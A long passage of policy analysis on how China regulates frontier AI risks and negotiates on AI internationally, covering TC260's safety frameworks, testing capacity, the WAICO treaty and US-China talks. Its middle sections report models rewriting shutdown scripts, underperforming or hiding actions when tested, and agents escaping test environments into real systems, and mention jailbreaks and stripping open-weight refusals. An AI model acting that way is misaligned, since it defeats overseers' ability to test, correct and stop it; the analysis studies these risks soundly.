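One reply to the critics is that content review and safety review use the same procedures, so officials could add questions about weapons mainly by revising a technical standard. Caputo suggests that China's experience tracking large numbers of algorithms may leave it better prepared than other jurisdictions if many more companies develop frontier models.

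For public chatbots, the evidence partly supports this. GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious requests even under public jailbreaks, which shows that a Chinese developer can train such refusals when it chooses to. Requiring developers to test models on a bank of questions about cyberattacks and weapons would probably bring weaker models closer to that level.

Testing for dangerous capabilities, however, is different from content review, in which reviewers mark sampled answers as acceptable or not. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated network attack that involves about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. They ran it ten times and allowed the model up to 100 million tokens (the small units of text a model processes) per attempt. To run such tests, Chinese reviewers would need specialists and secure computing facilities that content review has never required.

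Content tests and capability tests also treat refusals differently. A content reviewer passes a model for refusing a forbidden request. Capability testers want to know what the model could do if it did not refuse, so CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards before measuring their hacking skills. An open-weight model could refuse every question about weapons, pass an expanded content test and still be dangerous a day later, once someone had removed its refusals. A larger question bank would therefore leave the main risk from Chinese open-weight models in place.

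China has people who can test models for frontier risks. CAICT runs safety evaluations of domestic models, and CnAISDA brings together experts on frontier risks. Neither can keep a product off the market; that power remains with the CAC. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025 that the leadership's immediate priority was to promote AI for economic growth. A treaty on dangerous capabilities would require China to give these testers access to models before release and to require some authority to act on their findings.

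## The view that China is extending its rules to frontier risks

No Chinese rule yet gives weapons testers that access or obliges a regulator to act on their findings. Some observers think such rules are on the way. They expect China to cover the most severe risks in non-binding documents first, then in technical standards, and finally in rules with penalties. They accept that the gap critics describe is real but think it may be temporary.

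### How guidance could become a rule

The main evidence is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of risks and responses that TC260 has issued every September since 2024. Sheehan and Singer compare it with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, but they expect China to turn its version into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster.

One reason to think the AI Safety Governance Framework could shape binding rules is that TC260, which writes it under the CAC's guidance, also writes the technical standards that regulators use. Experts from universities, research labs and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the second version, published in 2025, so a standard based on it would be unlikely to surprise the industry. TC260 has also followed up quickly. In January 2025, four months after the first version, it circulated a draft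 plan of the standards needed to carry out the framework, and by October some of those standards, on labelling, had taken effect. Ten days after the second version came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. Even a recommended standard could have force, because officials could add its tests to the review that public chatbots already go through.

Some Chinese experts also see the framework as a change of direction. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the 2025 version a "major leap" in governance logic and argued that the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, according to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025). Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the update had brought existential risks into policy considerations,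 including the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction.

The CAC published Wang's commentary on its own website, so it evidently wanted people to read the framework this way. But the commentary is weak evidence of what the framework will achieve, since a regulator is unlikely to publish an expert who expects its framework to have little effect.

### How the three versions differ

TC260 released versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, 15 September 2025 and 14 September 2026. The first covered flaws in the technology and risks from its use. The second added wider effects on society, such as job losses, and a scale of five risk levels from "low" to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. A system's level depends on what people use it for, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Under the filing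 rules, by contrast, a model's abilities do not matter.

The 2024 version included a warning that AI could help malicious users obtain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons. The 2025 version added that training data often include basic knowledge about such weapons and that some systems can also search outside sources, so extremists might use a model to design or make them. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern training takes in knowledge with both civilian and military uses. TC260's proposed remedy was to keep sensitive weapons data out of training. Regulators could partly check this, because the generative AI measures already let them ask a provider about the source and type of its training data. But a capable model might still work out much of the missing information from ordinary chemistry and biology.

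TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) contains a detailed section on cyberattacks. It covers unskilled attackers who launch complex operations by instructing a model in plain language, and AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, which might decide to break into a computer to finish a legitimate job. The regulator also remained concerned about biology. Four days before the release, a brief in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, said in its headline that China's AI regulator was flagging loss-of-control and AI-biology risks.

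China's language on loss of control has become much more concrete. According to the summary in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), TC260 wrote in 2024 that nobody could rule out a future AI that acquired resources, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. It also recommended that humans make the final decision at critical stages, and that developers build in circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

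In 2026 TC260 described part of the danger as already present. In the preface to version 3.0, it wrote that AI has shown a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models improve themselves, and that people need to watch whether the technology will outrun human foresight and control. The Chinese wording is firmer than the summary in Thorbecke's (2026) column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, which says AI "may show" such a trend.

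A box in the text describes reported cases of models rewriting or disabling a shutdown script to keep working. In other cases, models recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. In still others, they broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no developers, but The Straits Times' article mentions two incidents from that summer. In July, escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round the restrictions of a British test environment.

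TC260 notes that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable. An unsafe model that behaved differently when it detected a test could pass the existing review of chatbots.

Sheehan and Singer describe the 2025 version as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. In it, TC260 warned that defects in a base model could spread to everything built on it and that criminals could more easily train malicious models. Its only remedy was to strengthen the assessment of such defects, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. In the 2026 version, TC260 acknowledges that users can remove or bypass an open model's safeguards and that no developer can repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit their developers' safety rules. Most leading Chinese models are open, so this criticism applies mainly to American companies.

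The new version also sets "red lines" for people who download and use open models, according to a state television interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). But the framework is voluntary, and a Chinese committee has little influence over someone who downloads a model in another country, so the developer's decision whether to publish the weights matters most.

Beijing may be moving towards controls on the release of open-weight models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, see a tiered approach taking shape. Developers could release basic capabilities freely, frontier capabilities would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. This would be the clearest extension of Chinese rules to frontier risks so far. But the last tier could serve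 as much to keep valuable technology from foreign rivals as to prevent harm, and a model kept in China could still be dangerous there.

TC260's 2026 framework gives AI agents more new space than any other topic. It lists stolen credentials, excessive permissions, misunderstood goals, tampered tools and corrupted memory as risks, and its appendix on managing agent risks is the longest of the three. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained that models have moved from answering questions to performing tasks, so their errors now have effects in the physical world. Wen stressed that the framework is not mandatory but said regulators might use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies.

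### Other steps, from laws to institutions

In a talk titled *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI sorts China's AI policy into layers, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. By this classification, the steps of the past year with the most legal force have the least to do with severe harm, which counts against the view that China is extending its rules to frontier risks.

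The step with the highest legal rank is the amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026. It assigns tasks such as risk monitoring to the state, so a developer could not violate it. Its value is that the CAC could now cite it as the higher-ranking basis for departmental rules on risk assessment. It is less clear whether such general wording would support an order to stop a training run.

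The revised Measures for Internet Information Services, still a draft, would rank next. If the final text gave developers specific duties on larger AI safety risks, it would support this view more strongly than any version of the framework.

China's newest binding AI rules cover human-like AI services. The CAC published a draft on 27 December 2025 for chatbots that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft required providers to watch for signs of addiction or self-harm and to hand a conversation to a human operator when a user seemed to be in danger. It also required training data to reflect core socialist values and traditional Chinese culture. According to Forkast, a trade news site, the measures have since become binding and require providers to file their algorithms and protect minors. The measures address a real harm, but the draft exempted research and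 internal company use, as the 2023 generative AI measures did, so it gave regulators no view of unreleased models.

The CAC and other bodies issued joint guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. Under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to detect, interrupt and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, bringing a term from the framework into a policy document. *China's first policy framework for AI* (2026) gives the document's title as "implementation opinions" and reports that agents in finance, healthcare, government and the courts will face stricter filing, testing and certification. Opinions set a direction for officials and companies, but ministries usually have to issue rules or standards before anyone faces a penalty.

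Technical work below this level is active but has little to do with weapons. In January 2026 the TC260 secretariat circulated a draft practice guide on the safe use of AI, written with banks, the health and emergency services, Huawei and Alibaba Cloud, among others. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026, *South China Morning Post*) reports that in July a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for AI models. Applications were due the day after the notice appeared.

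The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will test for 31 risks in five categories. The chatbot security standard has the same numbers, so the ministry has probably adopted that standard's list, which leaves out help with weapons and cyberattacks. The benchmark will also include attempts to jailbreak models, which is useful because a model that resists jailbreaks is harder to misuse for any purpose.

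The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) has no legal force. Leading Chinese institutions launched it at the French AI Action Summit in early 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Geopolitechs predicted in September 2025 that the new world AI organisation in Shanghai would replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. If that happens, Chinese safety researchers may lose some of their influence to diplomats.

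A general AI law, in preparation since 2023, could bring these measures together. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader legislation. On 3 November the planning commission went further and promised faster legislation and safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards could cover model development, which the current rules mostly do not.

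Legal scholars close to the process seem less hurried. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), which draws on interviews with Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University, favors continuing to pass rules for particular sectors and adopting a national law "once the necessary conditions are in place". It recommends that over the next three to five years China raise the rules on algorithm filing and security assessment to a higher legal rank when appropriate. That would help with a treaty by giving the CAC's strongest procedure a firmer legal basis. But the scholars' immediate priorities are removing barriers to AI development and settling questions about data, intellectual property and liability, and they mention safety "red lines" only in general terms.

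### A warning in the Party's theory journal

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, that could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a LessWrong post, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

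The essay matters because it appeared in *Qiushi*, which carries the leadership's own articles alongside pieces by officials and scholars. Its editors would hardly print a claim about human extinction that the leadership considered foolish. An official who wants stricter rules can now quote the essay to a ministry that doesn't want them. The essay also resembles the preface TC260 published two months earlier, so the concern has spread beyond one technical committee.

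The essay is not yet a policy, since it gives no ministry a task, a deadline or a budget. Other official bodies have also seemed less worried. A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The same newsletter reports that China's official white paper on arms control mentions AI and dual-use chemicals but no other way AI might help with weapons or cyberattacks. This omission matters more for treaties than the essay does, because the white paper sets out China's official position on arms control.

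### What has become binding so far

The past two years provide a partial test of this view. If the framework leads to rules, subjects that appeared in it early should by now be further along in rulemaking than those added later.

| Subject | Prominent in the framework since | What TC260 or regulators did next | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelling of AI output | September 2024 | Draft rule five days later, then a mandatory standard | Binding since September 2025 |
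| Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | September 2024 | Fuller warning in 2025 | Voluntary |
| Loss of human control | September 2024 | Fuller warnings in 2025 and 2026; a mention in the guidelines on agents | Voluntary |
| Emotional dependence on human-like AI | September 2025 | Draft rule in December 2025 | Binding |
| Grading of AI risks | September 2025 | Call for help in drafting a standard ten days later | Voluntary |
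| AI agents | September 2026 | Joint guidelines, issued four months before the framework | Policy guidance |

The order in which these subjects were regulated does not fit the prediction. A draft rule covered emotional dependence in a little over three months, while more than two years have passed without any binding test for weapons. The two subjects that now have binding rules both concern what a public service shows people or how it affects its users, which the CAC usually regulates.

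The labelling rule is also weaker evidence than it looks. The CAC could not have written the draft in the five days after the framework appeared, and the duty to label synthetic media goes back to 2019. The rule and the framework probably came out of the same work, so this does not show that the framework produced the rule. The rules on human-like services are a better example, although the CAC may already have been planning them.

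The drafters of the chatbot security standard left the 2024 passage on self-copying AI and biological and chemical weapons out of the main text of the 2025 version, perhaps because they wanted only requirements that a company could test. Anyone who expects concerns to move steadily from guidance to standards needs to explain this omission.

Supporters can reply that two years is too short a time to expect a new rule. About four years passed between the Party's alarm over Toutiao's algorithm in 2017 and a draft rule, so a danger that TC260 first described in 2024 might not lead to one until 2028. The evidence therefore cannot yet refute the view. On that timeline, a foreign government negotiating in the next year or two would be dealing with the current rules.

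The closest thing to a binding rule on a dangerous capability comes from outside this system. In October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on malicious-code technology. These would have the force of law, but they would restrict only who outside China can get the technology and would not require any Chinese company to test a model.

### Whether regulators could run the tests

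Chinese officials are fairly open about how much testing still has to improve. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology support centre, which helped write version 3.0, said China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Researchers abroad tested the strength of the guardrails on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

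In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. A treaty could use that system, especially the third parties, if foreign governments trusted them. However, the framework does not require companies to use third parties.

CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, has tested models for some years. Its safety benchmark included topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but the May 2025 update reported only how often models made things up, according to ChinAI. CAICT may have results on the other topics, but foreign governments cannot learn from them unless it publishes them. In January 2026 CAICT described the defences against AI risks as still exploratory and said testing was getting harder.

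There is better evidence that Chinese organisations can measure misuse. The think tank that ranked loss of control as a lesser priority also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Concordia AI launched the second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in July 2026 and reported in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Regulators could use findings like these, but no Chinese rule requires a developer to respond to them.

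### The drive to spread AI through the economy

The government has much firmer plans for using AI than for limiting it. The State Council's August 2025 "AI Plus" strategy calls for 70% adoption of AI agents across smart devices and public services by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to The Wire's *China's landmark framework for agentic AI and why it matters*. Local officials can measure their progress towards these targets, but no equivalent target exists for the share of frontier models that pass a test for dangerous capabilities.

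TC260 builds the same priority into its safety framework. The first section of version 3.0 calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority", while making risk prevention the starting point and the goal. Version 3.0 also lists foreign export controls on chips and software as a safety risk. The drafters therefore see falling behind the United States as one of the dangers, and a treaty that slowed Chinese developers could look like a security threat.

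Limiting open-weight models could seriously hurt Chinese AI companies. Cheung and Wang attribute Beijing's support for these models to a shortage of computing power, which leading Chinese AI founders estimate leaves China about two years behind the United States. Chinese companies use open-weight models to make up for that shortage, and a security review of frontier models would interfere with this. That is probably why developers remain free to publish open weights even though the framework's warnings about them have grown more specific.

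The two aims do not always conflict. The Wire argues that adoption on this scale needs a governance framework first, because without clear standards and liability rules, companies will not invest and regulators will not allow agents into sensitive fields. A government that wants agents in hospitals and courts has its own reasons to make sure people can stop them. On this reasoning, rules on the reliability and control of agents are quite likely to become binding in the next few years. The economic plan gives the government much less reason to test models for weapons capabilities, since a model that could help someone make a pathogen might still work well as an office assistant.

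Sheehan and Singer (2025) similarly thought that China gave more weight to development than to risk in both rhetoric and practice, but that detailed work on standards might be giving substance to talk about safety that had been mostly symbolic. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) came with an official English translation and a stated aim, in its introduction, of building consensus among governments. Even so, Sheehan and Singer concluded that TC260 was writing mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, and was not laying the groundwork for any specific international agreement.

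Version 3.0 is more useful to a negotiator. In it, TC260 calls for research into common norms for catastrophic AI risks and for the early creation of a global governance framework, with a leading role for the Shanghai organisation. These are requests to other governments as much as promises by China, and TC260, a standards committee, has no power to negotiate them. The foreign ministry, the State Council and the Party leadership would decide whether China offers to bind itself on any of these risks.

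## The view that diplomacy, not domestic regulation, decides what China signs

Those bodies do not write chatbot rules, and some observers think they would reach much the same decision without the rules. On this view, Beijing judges an international text by whether it leaves China free to govern AI at home, whether China had an equal part in writing it, and how it would affect the rivalry with the United States. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, a column in Singapore's *Straits Times*, argues that Beijing wants to take part as an equal where governments set AI standards.

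If diplomacy rather than domestic regulation decides what China signs, China would sometimes accept from one partner what it has refused from a larger group, and it would make promises on subjects its domestic AI rules do not cover. It has done both, but so far only in statements that require little of it.

### Sovereignty, equal standing and rivalry

In Chinese AI diplomacy, sovereignty mainly means that each government decides what AI systems may do and say on its own territory. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, traces this principle from China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative to the founding agreement of WAICO, a new organisation in Shanghai, in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian grouping that includes China, Russia and India, also agreed to coordinate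 AI rules and standards "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty", according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

The principle protects content control above all. Foreign inspectors testing how a Chinese model answers questions about weapons could also see how it answers questions about the Party. If the government let them judge the answers about weapons, it might find it harder to stop them from judging those about the Party.

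China's call for equal standing is partly a complaint about who has hosted AI summits. Britain, South Korea, France and India held the main ones between 2023 and 2026, and Beijing criticised them for sidelining developing countries' priorities, according to *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, an explainer in the Indian foreign affairs magazine India's World. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for "a symphony of international cooperation" rather than a solo by one country.

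Rivalry with the United States gives Beijing a practical reason for caution, because a treaty without the United States would bind Chinese developers but not American ones. The Trump administration has opposed global rules fairly consistently. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. At a UN dialogue in July 2026, Washington argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Beijing presented its cheap open models as a public good that could reduce inequality, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

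### Proposals and statements, 2023 to 2025

The table lists the seven main items in China's record on AI since 2023. Only the WAICO agreement is a treaty, and none of the seven limits what a developer may train or release.

| Date | Item | Kind | What China undertook |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Unilateral proposal | Nothing specific |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Joint statement | To cooperate on the risks of the most capable models |
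| November 2024 | Biden-Xi meeting in Lima | Joint statement, published in matching accounts | To keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| July 2025 | Action Plan for Global Governance of AI | Unilateral proposal | Nothing specific |
| July 2026 | WAICO agreement | Treaty | To join and help pay for an organisation |
| September 2026 | Trump-Xi summit in Washington | Joint undertaking, announced in separate statements | To set up a channel for AI incidents |
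| November 2026 | Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen | Separate accounts with no shared text | Human involvement in military decisions, in the American account only |

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a forum in Beijing for countries in China's Belt and Road programme. It called on all countries to respect one another's sovereignty, test AI systems according to risk and keep them under human control. It also opposed exclusive blocs and technological barriers. The United States had tightened its controls on chip exports to China the day before. The drafters must have finished their text before then, but the controls dating from 2022 were an obvious target.

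Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British summit, along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and agreed to work together to understand the risks. China's generative AI measures had been in force for less than three months and required no tests for such harm. China therefore endorsed concern about frontier risks before its own regulators had done much about them, which fits the diplomatic view well. Signing also gave Beijing a place at a summit from which some Western politicians had wanted to exclude it.

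Military AI provides a closer test of this view. At a conference in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action" on military AI, which included a passage on keeping human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Reuters reported that China sent a representative but did not endorse the blueprint. Two months later, in Lima, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments said so publicly.

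China's domestic AI rules did not change in any relevant way between September and November, and none of them deals with weapons. The setting did change, from a large conference led by American allies to a meeting of two presidents. The Seoul blueprint covered much more than nuclear weapons, so China may have objected to another part of it. Even so, this contrast is the best single piece of evidence that the partner and the format matter more than domestic regulation.

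In July 2025, three days after the Trump administration released an action plan about winning the AI race, China published its own plan at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in the English text carried by Xinhua, describes AI as an "international public good". It calls for a system for testing AI risks and for governments to share information about threats, but sets no deadlines or duties for any country. On the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI organisation, and the proposal became a treaty within a year.

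### What the WAICO agreement requires

Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, analysed the agreement article by article (2026). Article 2 gives the organisation four purposes, which are to develop people-centred AI that is available to all, widen cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, narrow the gap between countries in access to AI, and address its risks together.

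Article 3 sets out WAICO's functions and restricts them to civilian AI. WAICO will match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, help members build their own capacity, and encourage open-source development. It will also "align and coordinate" members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. This coordination among governments is the closest the text comes to regulation.

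A member's clearest duty is to pay annual contributions. The Council, in which all members meet, sets these on a scale modelled on that of the Universal Postal Union, which groups countries into contribution classes. The Council may also consider a country's level of development. Governments, companies and individuals can also donate if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's aims. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and still owes what it has not paid.

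Magliveras describes no duty to test a model, report an incident, admit an inspector or pass a domestic law. So Z.ai could publish the weights of its next model on the same terms whether or not China joined.

Magliveras thinks WAICO could later produce binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. This seems optimistic, because none of the listed functions clearly lets the Council impose rules on members. Still, China proposed and hosts the organisation, yet the voting rules protect it less than one might expect, and it has no veto. The Council decides by consensus where it can, but if every effort fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can carry a decision. A quorum is two-thirds of all members, so with 38 members, 18 votes could be enough if only 26 members attended.

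China probably risked little by accepting majority decisions on AI, because nearly all the other members want Chinese technology, training or investment, and the subjects open to a vote are mild. But its acceptance is at least a precedent, and a stricter treaty could copy the procedure.

### Who joined WAICO, and whether it is in force

Twenty-nine countries signed on 16 July 2026. According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), eight more followed at the end of the month: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. A 38th had joined by November. Of the 37 that SESEC lists, 16 are in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Georgia and Serbia). SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that they cover nearly half the world's land and population.

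Neither the United States nor any European Union member signed. The magazine India's World expects no Western or strongly Western-aligned country to join. India sent a delegation to the Shanghai conference but was the only founding member of BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, not to join. The magazine attributes this to India's relations with China and its worries about Chinese influence over critical technology.

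Magliveras suggests that European governments have little interest because the EU's AI Act already regulates AI. The Council of Europe also concluded a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in 2024, though Magliveras reports that fewer than half the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it. China is not a signatory. The two AI treaties therefore have largely different members, and neither binds both China and the United States.

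This membership limits what WAICO can do about frontier models. The most capable ones come from the United States and China, and SESEC notes that most WAICO members have limited technological capabilities. If the Council ever agreed on a ceiling on dangerous capabilities, it would restrict almost only Chinese companies, and Beijing has no reason to accept that while American developers stay outside.

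The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, which Magliveras thinks was meant to let the organisation start early. China ratified first. Russia's government accepted the agreement in a decree published on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported. Acceptance normally has the same legal effect as ratification, so Russia is probably the second. It is unclear whether a third country has followed, so the agreement may not yet be in force. Xi nevertheless announced in July that the organisation had come into being, according to a foreign ministry briefing reported by Mchunu (2026) in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*.

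Magliveras worries about what happens if few others ratify. With three members, two would make a quorum, and Magliveras writes that a single vote could then pass a decision. That could happen only if the second member abstained, since one vote out of two falls short of the required two-thirds. The broader worry is fair, because a body with three members could hardly be called a world body.

Supporters of the diplomatic view can cite WAICO as their best example. China went from proposing the organisation to ratifying its text in under sixteen months. The text respects sovereignty, puts the headquarters in Shanghai and places no limit on Chinese companies. Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in India's World, explains China's motives with little reference to domestic AI rules. He thinks Beijing is keen to show leadership while Washington retreats from setting global norms, and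 hopes to win support for a state-centred approach to technology.

### Amodei's proposal and China's answer

China was much less enthusiastic about an American plan that September. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown of AI development and warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk". Lim notes that Amodei's essay described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes.

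On 14 September foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI. The same day, TC260 published the third version of its safety framework, which includes warnings about models that evade shutdown. Chinese officials were therefore taking loss of control seriously even as they rejected an American's plan to deal with it. Beijing most likely objected to the plan's terms, under which China would join last in an arrangement that others had designed partly to stay ahead of it.

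But this is weaker evidence than it looks. Amodei runs a company and could not offer China a treaty, so Guo was answering an essay and did not have to say what China would accept instead. The American government did not back the plan either. That month, Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins," and played down the need for a slowdown.

Ten days after Guo's remarks, Xi was far more conciliatory in Washington, saying that the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. Chinese AI policy had not changed in those ten days, so the difference in tone probably came from the occasion, a state visit with Xi as Trump's equal.

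### The incident channel agreed in Washington

Chinese and American trade officials prepared for the summit at an eighth round of economic talks, held in the United States in the days before it. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry as calling it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. American and Chinese officials had already held an AI dialogue outside that mechanism, in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden.

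Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the talks had taken place, whereas Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) reported that the two sides still intended to seek a dialogue. Perhaps both were right, if the negotiators discussed AI during the trade talks and planned a separate series of meetings.

On 26 September, after the summit, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. They would also discuss the risks and benefits of AI, with a dialogue in November, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The report describes the Chinese foreign ministry's statement as a single page, light on details.

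The White House account added that the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese state media's English reports of Xi's remarks in November still used "artificial intelligence". The difference in terms is harmless, but it shows how far an American summary can go beyond what Beijing puts into practice.

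The alert channel is the only item in the record that would require the two governments to act repeatedly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. In mid-November, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without a definition of a serious incident, neither government could easily show that the other had failed to report one.

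The leaders reached this agreement alongside a two-month extension of their trade truce, plans to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, Chinese purchases of American coal and talks on rare earths. If diplomacy decides what China signs, one would expect AI to appear this way, as one item in a wider bargain. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make the relationship more durable. But because the channel is part of that bargain, either government could suspend it in a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan.

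It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent said the two countries had launched a new dialogue on AI. Six days later, EconoTimes still described the talks as upcoming. Neither Xinhua's readout of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November nor Reuters' report of Bessent's remarks the next day mentioned a separate session. The governments may have met quietly, or treated the leaders' conversation as enough.

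### Two accounts of Shenzhen

By October the United States and China were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of their leaders' next meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, their third meeting of the year after Beijing in May and Washington in September.

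According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said China and the United States should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. Xinhua presented this as Xi's own proposal and reported no agreement on military AI.

Bessent's version went much further. He told CNBC after returning home that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and called this very important, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. In one description of the agreement, humans would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes; in the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that chose its own target during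 a battle would break the first version but perhaps not the second, since a human commander might have launched the operation.

In Lima in 2024, both governments published the same point about nuclear weapons, so each could quote the other's words. After Shenzhen, by contrast, the United States has only Treasury Secretary Bessent's recollection. Xi may well have agreed in conversation, and the general phrase "human control" is compatible with what Bessent described. But Beijing has not had to deny anything, and a foreign government could not treat the American account as a Chinese commitment.

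### Chip controls and the terms of a limit

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced AI chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese customers had ordered few while the country tried to build its own chips. Michelle Ng (2026) writes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the controls caused new friction around an otherwise warm meeting.

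Washington has also begun to control access to models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly restricted foreign nationals' use of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, until the company added safeguards, according to India's World. In Shanghai the following month, Xi criticised the "overstretching" of national security in AI. Beijing can therefore present American safety measures as part of an effort to hold China back, and the measures are hard to separate from that effort when the same department runs both.

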